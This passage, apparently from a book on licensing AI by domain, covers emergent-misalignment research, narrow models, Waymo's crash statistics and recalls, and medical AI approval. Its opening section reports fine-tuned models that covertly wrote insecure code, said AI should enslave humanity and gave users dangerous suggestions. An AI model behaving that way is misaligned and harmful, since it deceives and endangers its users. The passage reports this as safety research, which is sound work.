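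Training can also change how a model behaves in domains that the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues report a case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples covered only programming.

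They then asked the model about other topics. About a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of open-ended questions were malicious. It said AI should enslave humanity, praised dictators, and gave bored users dangerous suggestions. The original model had given no such answers. The new model gave them less often on a wider set of questions, and it still behaved normally most of the time.

When Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code, it didn't start to misbehave. It also stayed almost entirely well behaved when they trained it on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something more like "I am the kind of assistant that harms its users", and applied it everywhere.

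Other researchers soon found the same effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and up to 40% of some models' answers were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported finding patterns inside the model that corresponded to a malicious character. They also undid most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

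These experiments don't mean that specialising a general model makes it malicious. The secure code was just as narrow as the insecure code and did no harm. The problem was also easy to fix once people knew about it, but they might not notice it. Suppose a company adapts a general model for medicine using training data that contains a batch of subtly harmful advice. Tests of the model's medical advice might reveal that the advice is poor, but they wouldn't show that the model had also become willing to deceive people about money. An authority that licenses a model for one domain would need to check its conduct in others, even if it never intends to allow the model to work there.

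The effect also helps explain why filtering sometimes fails. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data does not reliably produce a model that resists requests for it, and sometimes makes the model easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

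### A model that was narrow from the start

None of these difficulties arises if the model never becomes general. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built Mini-Enedina, a language model that only calculates how a loaded machine shaft bends, where the stress falls and when the metal will fatigue. It has 37.5 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 75,000 times as many.

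The model's training data contained no text from the internet. Leitão Filho and colleagues generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with a program that solves it and a set of checked numerical results. On 6,000 problems it hadn't seen, the model's answers always had the right structure and always passed an automatic check of their numbers. But on the hardest and longest problems, it stopped in the right place only 85% of the time.

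Asked about history or literature, Mini-Enedina produces repetitive nonsense. By the standards of its own designers this is a flaw, because they say a narrow model should recognise a question outside its field and decline. But nobody is likely to mistake the nonsense for advice. Leitão Filho and colleagues express the benefit as a sum over all domains *d*:

expected harm = Σ (chance that a question is about *d*) × (error rate in *d*) × (harm from an error in *d*)

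A general model adds to the sum in every domain where it makes convincing mistakes, while a narrow model that is almost always right in its own field and useless elsewhere adds very little. The formula covers only honest mistakes, though, so it leaves out the harm a narrow model could do by giving accurate answers to someone with bad intentions.

The experiment is weak evidence that narrow models perform better. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not train a general model on the same 60,000 problems, so they can't say whether training from scratch gave Mini-Enedina any advantage. No engineer has checked its answers, and the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems. That generator already solves them, so anyone who has it can get the answers without the model. The researchers predict that a billion-parameter model trained only on structural mechanics would beat a general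 model a hundred times larger, but they haven't tested this.

Mini-Enedina is more useful as evidence about safety, because nothing in its training could have taught it a hidden skill at persuasion. We can't be sure of that with a filtered general model. But Mini-Enedina can't read an engineer's email, notice that the shaft is the wrong part to worry about, or even analyse a flat plate. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest using a general model to pass each question to the right specialist model, which would reintroduce a system whose limits are much harder to establish.

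### Knowledge and skill

Developers can withhold some knowledge from a model. A fact about a particular virus appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has read none of them has to get the fact elsewhere. Skill at working out why something fails is harder to remove because a model practises it in nearly every programming task, proof and experiment. Removing all of that practice would also remove most of what customers pay for. So far neither Moonshot nor the researchers who study filtering and unlearning have produced a general model that remains excellent at programming but can't use that skill for attacks.

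Filtering training data should therefore help most when a dangerous task depends on facts that are scarce and hard to look up, as some in biology are. It should help least in computer security, where an attacker can give the model a program and have it look for flaws. A developer's statement that a model was not trained on a subject is useful to a regulator, but to find out whether the model can do the task, the regulator should test it with the missing information supplied.

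## Robotaxis and the standard of outperforming people

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the fullest trial so far of the rule that software may act alone where it outperforms people. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than people would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In November 2026, California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The 95% figure covers only surface streets, so the ban does not contradict it.

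California let Waymo carry passengers without first requiring proof that its software outperformed people, as the rule would. Waymo could hardly have provided that proof, because the crash rate of driverless cars can only be measured by letting them drive without a driver. Waymo relies on a safety case before each release and uses crash statistics as a check afterward. Any licensing authority would face the same problem and would have to let software work unsupervised somewhere before the best evidence existed.

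### From Phoenix to the freeways

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) describes an expansion process that includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads.

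Each new city widens the operational design domain, which in California requires approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers there. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to serve more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission approved both requests in August (CPUC, 2026).

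Waymo also extended the domain to freeways, opening them to public riders in November 2025. A year later, it offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, which makes most of the driving easier. But a car that can't handle a situation creates a new danger if it stops in a freeway lane, whereas on a quiet street it can usually stop and wait.

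When a Waymo encounters something it can't interpret, it can request more information about the scene from a remote worker. The worker answers, and the software goes on driving. The car is still autonomous because nobody approves each decision, but its crash record reflects the performance of both the software and the staff. A licence based on that record should require the same level of support.

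Remote help can also run out. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to pull its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco. Waymo explained that its software could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a worker, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Like the hospitals in the pharmacy example, the remote staff had enough capacity for an ordinary day but not for the worst one.

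### How the human benchmark works

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods, so it weights each small area by how much Waymo drives there. It then raises the number of human injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

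The unit also matters, because a crash often involves more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so it has to compare its crash rate with the human rate per vehicle. Using the human rate per crash would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

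The table gives crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
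| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The last column varies mostly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the human rate in Phoenix. A licensing rule that required software to be 80% better than local drivers would therefore allow Waymo in San Francisco but not in Phoenix, even though Waymo's crash rate is lower in Phoenix.

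### How certain the figures are

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have been in about 58. Luck could have made such a small count larger or smaller. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For injury crashes of any severity, the percentages imply about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval for the reduction is much narrower, from roughly 79% to 85%.

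These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the human benchmark. But the main adjustment to that benchmark, a correction for unreported crashes, is too small to explain the result. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.9 there. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time by chance.

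Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 3.8 million miles, it found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. A study over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

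Waymo took part in all of these studies. It also publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Waymo (2026) published an earlier update with a comment from Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute. She said the consistency across cities supports the conclusions, and she thought the company had paid significant attention to making the comparison fair.

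One criticism is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says it can't calculate their crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does compare its software in tests with a model of an alert driver looking at the hazard. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, though people crash more at night. None of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow.

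Waymo's cars have no driver to injure and often have no passengers, which may explain a small part of the difference in injuries. But crashes in which an airbag went off fell by the same 82%, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

The gains are also uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so we can't tell from them how many rear-end crashes happened because a robotaxi braked unexpectedly.

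A more basic objection is that an average is the wrong test. Philip Koopman and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless car must also obey legal and ethical constraints and enforce its own operating limits. A car that enters a closed lane may fail all of these requirements without hitting anyone.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet struggles to measure them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 3/*n* rule for 95% confidence, rearranged to find the distance needed:

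*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The American fatality rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet, which was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, would need less than 16 months.

Passing this test would only show that the cars were probably no deadlier than average. A fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, more than 30 times Waymo's total, to measure a death rate of that size to within 20%.

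Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to pass the simplest test even with no deaths, and its driverless cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

The table extends Kalra and Paddock's calculation to fleets that have had fatal crashes.

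| Fatal crashes so far | Highest plausible rate after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

With two fatal crashes, the best estimate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the national rate, but the true rate could plausibly be more than twice the national one. A fleet with the national rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 43% of the time. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about another year and a half without a fatal crash to pass the test.

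Both crashes should be counted, even though in each case somebody else ran into the Waymo. The human statistics include drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out crashes where the Waymo was not at fault would bias the comparison in its favour.

The national figure is also only a rough standard. It counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo has published a better benchmark, the fatal crash rate of human-driven cars in the cities where it operates, but says its cars have not driven far enough to use it.

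The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show that deaths fell by 95%. Both of these crashes appear to meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, which would make them two of its three serious crashes. Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, provide some indirect evidence that its software prevents deaths. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they covered only situations that had already killed people with human drivers, so they couldn't reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that the software might make.

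### School buses

Waymo's most persistent fault on surface streets is that its cars sometimes stop for a school bus but set off again too early. Drivers in the United States must stay stopped while the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo reported the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA inferred from that mileage and its discussions with the company that similar incidents had probably happened before. Austin's school district soon reported 19 such incidents. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.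 The district then asked Waymo to stop operating near schools, and CBT News reported that the company refused.

Waymo said it had finished updating every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, and that the total number of incidents isn't public.

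Without that total, nobody can say whether Waymo is worse than people at this task. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that human motorists illegally pass stopped school buses around 40 million times in a school year. Waymo's cars might do so less often per stopped bus they meet. If so, a standard that only required them to outperform people could allow them to keep passing buses illegally, which few parents would accept.

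There is good reason to expect more of the software than of human drivers, because a company that corrects its software should correct every car, while a traffic ticket changes only one motorist's behaviour. Drexler's case for fleets that pool their experience depends on developers making such corrections promptly. The incidents after November 2025 suggest that Waymo had not fully corrected this error, or had introduced another with the same effect.

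Federal investigators are also examining a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo near an elementary school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo told NHTSA that the injuries were minor. An alert human driver might have hit the child too, perhaps harder, so this crash is much weaker evidence of a fault than the bus incidents are.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

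According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones on two days in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It wrote an update that recognised the zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began restoring freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last driverless vehicle received the update.

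The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

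Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes and still has no permanent remedy. The other covers intersections where a person is directing traffic, and it followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the Waymo was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

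Press reports give different numbers of recalled cars. The Machine Record, which collects reports of AI incidents, cites one that gives 3,871. That number comes from the earlier construction-zone recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive themselves on freeways. Rivers gives 4,488, which is probably right because it comes from the new recall documents and apparently covers the whole driverless fleet, including the sixth generation.

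Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes recalled ones by sending out new software. If it has no fix, it can narrow the domain in which they operate. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software might slow a car for standing water and then drive it into the water. SFist (2026) reports that later that month Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because cars had driven into floods.

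### Better on average and worse at rare tasks

A fleet can fail badly at a rare task without much effect on its average. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles on every kind of road. A robotaxi has 0.7 on ordinary roads, but 40 in closed lanes, ten times the human rate. If one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, its overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 40 ≈ 0.704

That is still 82% better than people. The numbers for closed lanes are invented, but an authority that looked only at the total would never notice a problem like this.

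Crash statistics can also miss dangerous driving when it doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not raise its crash rate even if its data covered freeways. Driving past a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody either. An authority that waited for crashes would not act until a car hit a construction worker or a child.

People manage most of these tasks without special practice because they understand what the objects on the road are for. A row of cones means somebody may be working behind it. An officer weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on wants everyone to stay back, and most drivers can work this out the first time they see it. A driving system may need many examples, and its developers may not know which ones are missing until a car gets the situation wrong.

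A large fleet also meets rare situations far more often than any person does. Waymo treats 220 million miles as more than 250 lifetimes of human driving. A situation that a typical driver meets once in a lifetime would come up more than four times a week for Waymo's cars, which together drive 4 million miles a week. If the software handles it badly, several cars may make the same mistake in one place, as seven did in the Bay Area in May.

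The average still matters. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with serious injury or death about every eight days, and that benefit counts even if the software mishandles traffic cones. But an authority would do better to require both a good average and success on a separate list of tasks the cars must not fail, such as stopping for school buses and obeying police. It could test many of these tasks on a closed course in a few days, without waiting for the cars to drive hundreds of millions of miles.

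### Taking back part of a permission

On 11 November 2026 the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to exclude freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the cars had kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

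Rides on surface streets continued. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, although the order applied only in California, and said it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California had therefore let Waymo drive in more places in August and barred its cars from one type of road in November without having to judge the software as a whole.

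Here, licensing by domain worked roughly as its supporters hope. Most of the known benefit comes from driving on surface streets, which the ban still allowed. If regulators had grounded the entire fleet for a month, there would have been about four more serious crashes, based on Waymo's estimate. The company had no published comparison with human drivers on freeways, so regulators gave up no demonstrated benefit by closing freeways to Waymo.

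The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt, judging the cars by what they did near construction workers instead of waiting for crash statistics. But it acted only after Waymo had twice restricted and then restored its freeway service. A permit that set a limit in advance, such as two entries into closed lanes after an update, would have stopped the rides in October.

Withdrawing part of a permission works well when the boundary is easy to observe. It's easy to tell whether a car is on a freeway, and the company can remove freeways from its maps in a day. It's harder to exclude a situation that can come up anywhere, such as an officer waving traffic through an intersection. School buses are an intermediate case. Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, as Austin's school district wanted, but the district issues no permit that it could amend to require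 this.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives the United States would lose by waiting for nearly perfect automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands within the first couple of decades and often more than half a million over longer periods.

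In these projections, the early policy saves more lives because cars that are slightly better than people prevent deaths immediately and then improve with use. The results depend on how quickly the cars improve and spread, and on the public's patience, since a bad enough disaster could lead governments to ban cars that would have saved lives.

On surface streets, Waymo has passed RAND's strictest threshold, 90%, for serious crashes, though the low end of the confidence interval falls below it. For injury crashes of any severity, it has passed the 75% threshold but not the 90% threshold. Waiting for perfection on surface streets would be hard to justify. Waymo has not yet published evidence that its cars are even 10% safer than people on freeways, so RAND's argument gives no reason to rush them back there.

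The same reasoning doesn't easily apply to general AI, because people can correct a car's software after a crash but might not be able to correct a general AI after losing control of it.

### Cruise and Tesla

One rare situation can end a robotaxi service, as happened to Cruise, which General Motors owned. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, as its software was meant to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have stayed put or got out to look.

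California suspended Cruise's permits that month, citing public safety, as The Truth About Cars reported in *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, which the company denied. The DMV could restrict Waymo to surface streets because it could see what the cars were doing wrong. A regulator has a much harder time limiting a permit to the safe part of a domain when it doubts that the operator is reporting its failures. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

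Tesla's record is harder to judge. It began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. That year it withheld the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA as confidential business information. Tesla also publishes crash rates for customers who use its driver-assistance software, but they must watch the road and take over when necessary. The rates therefore measure a person and software together, and many of the miles are on freeways, where people crash less often.

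An authority that required proof of superiority could not license Tesla's cars on those figures, however good the software might be. Tesla had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles in California, where the State Assembly described Waymo in 2026 as the only company with one. Waymo's record should count in favour of its own combination of software, sensors and remote staff, but it is very weak evidence about another company's cars.

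### How narrow a driving system still is

A robotaxi used to be a clear example of a narrow system. Engineers wrote separate programs to recognise objects, predict their movements and choose a path, and trained them on driving data. General models now play a growing part. In 2024 Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images directly into a planned path. It could process only a few images at a time and required too much computation for ordinary use in a car.

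In December 2025 Waymo described its own foundation model, which underlies its driving software, its simulator and the program that grades its driving. Part of it is a vision-language model, which connects images with words. Waymo trained that part using Gemini so that it could draw on Gemini's broad knowledge of the world in unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo uses large models of this kind to train smaller ones that can run in the car. In 2026 it introduced a simulator developed from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds.

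The system in the car is still narrow in what it can do, because it makes driving decisions and cannot send email or move money. Its narrowness comes partly from its training and partly from the machinery it controls, so it falls somewhere between AlphaFold and a medical assistant built on a chatbot. An inspector could no longer assume that the model knows only about roads, but could still check what it can operate.

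Waymo has chosen to get some of its software's knowledge of the world from a general model, which weakens the idea that society could have excellent narrow systems without general ones. A rule against deploying general models to the public would still let Waymo use one in its laboratory, but a rule against building them would take away a tool the company uses to prepare its cars for unusual scenes, where they have performed worst.

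## Medical AI and approval by intended use

An authorisation for medical software specifies a purpose, a kind of patient and a kind of user, much as a robotaxi permit specifies roads. The company may market the software only for that intended use, even if it can do more. The United States has regulated medical devices in roughly this way since 1976, so medicine has the longest record of anything like licensing by domain. But a device only has to be reasonably safe and effective, which does not require outperforming a doctor. Most authorised medical AI also leaves the decision to a clinician.

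### Why most authorised AI gives advice

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The American Hospital Association estimates that more than 96% of AI devices came through a route called 510(k), the trade magazine 24x7 reports. A company using this route shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, with the same intended use and comparable technology and test results.

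This route favours software that advises doctors. Early AI devices marked suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check, so a company with a better version can cite an existing device. A company whose software reads scans without a radiologist has a new intended use and usually no existing device to cite. It must take a slower route and show that the software's errors are tolerable when nobody checks its readings.

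In 2016 Congress also exempted some advisory software from device law. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to a clinician who can independently review the reasons for them, as long as it doesn't analyse images or signals. So keeping a doctor in charge can spare a company a large trial, and sometimes any FDA review. It also leaves the doctor responsible for the decision, even though Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person doesn't always improve the result.

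### IDx-DR: a device that decides alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for damage that diabetes can cause to the blood vessels of the retina. This damage can lead to blindness, which doctors can usually prevent if they find the damage early. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

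Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and colleagues describe its trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and had usable results for 819. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin determined who had the disease by grading wider photographs and three-dimensional scans of the same eyes. The team set passing marks in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device clears.

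| Measure | Passing mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Sensitivity narrowly passed the threshold, and its true value could plausibly be a few points below it. The percentages are adjusted because the team deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. In the raw counts, the software caught 173 of the 198 people who had the disease, and it sent 65 people who didn't have it to a specialist. The 25 cases it missed made up about 4% of the people it cleared.

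This trial didn't test doctors alongside IDx-DR, so it can't show that the software is superhuman. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly found about a third to three-quarters of cases. These figures suggest the software might do better, but the specialists examined different patients.

The fixed performance thresholds made sense because many patients would otherwise get no examination. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so even a perfect specialist would find only about half the cases. Software that catches 87% of cases would find more if every patient's regular clinic used it. A rule that AI must outperform specialists before it acts alone could have blocked a device that helped people who never saw a specialist.

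The authorisation for IDx-DR covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and it specifies which camera to use. IDx-DR doesn't look for glaucoma or tumours. A specialist examining the same eyes might notice either, and a patient who gets a negative result might wrongly conclude that her eyes are healthy. A narrow device can therefore perform its intended task well without fully replacing the specialist.

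### MASAI: delegating part of a decision

Sweden's MASAI trial gave AI a smaller part of the work. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In this trial, software scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. A person still made every decision about whether to call a woman back.

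The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer that appears after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They chose it because screening missed some of these cancers.

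| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI group's rate of interval cancer was no more than 20% higher than the control group's. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not prove an improvement.

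The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

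MASAI is still much stronger evidence than most medical AI has, because it randomised patients and measured a later health outcome. It supports letting software choose which mammograms need a second reader, but it doesn't show that software could clear low-risk mammograms alone, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state waived some of its rules for the company to allow this. The system asks about the patient's health and medicines, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

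The conditions resemble those that supporters of licensing propose. The system may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of about 190 common drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the system.

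A limit of 250 renewals is low for such a common task. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 1.2%. If the system then renewed 100,000 prescriptions in that class, it could still make 1,200 serious errors. The check should catch a system that makes serious errors often, but it can't show that the system makes as few as a good pharmacist.

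Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had given the state results from 500 urgent care cases, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. The plans differed in four cases, and the figure doesn't show who was right in any of them. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the hard part is noticing what has changed since the last prescription. For instance, some common blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus, so the system has to find out whether the patient has become pregnant. But people who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, so a fair comparison would also count the harm from late or missed renewals.

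The AMA, the main American doctors' association, has objected to AI doing this kind of work. A resolution submitted to its 2026 annual meeting, citing an article about Doctronic, proposed drafting laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe (AMA (2026)). The AMA announced that delegates then adopted policies under which AI should serve as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". Whyte, the association's head, made a milder argument about Utah's trial in an op-ed, writing that physicians must trust that someone has rigorously evaluated these systems before clinics adopt them (quoted in Henry (2026), *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

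Better evidence from Utah could answer Whyte's argument, but the adopted policy would not allow an AI system to act alone, however good its record.

### What Microsoft's simulated cases leave out

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* summarises the company's study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

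Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft explained the method in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). MAI-DxO directs a general language model to play a panel of doctors. One lists possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against them, and another tracks the cost of tests. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what a human doctor or MAI-DxO asks for. If either orders a test that the patient never had, this model makes up a result that fits the case.

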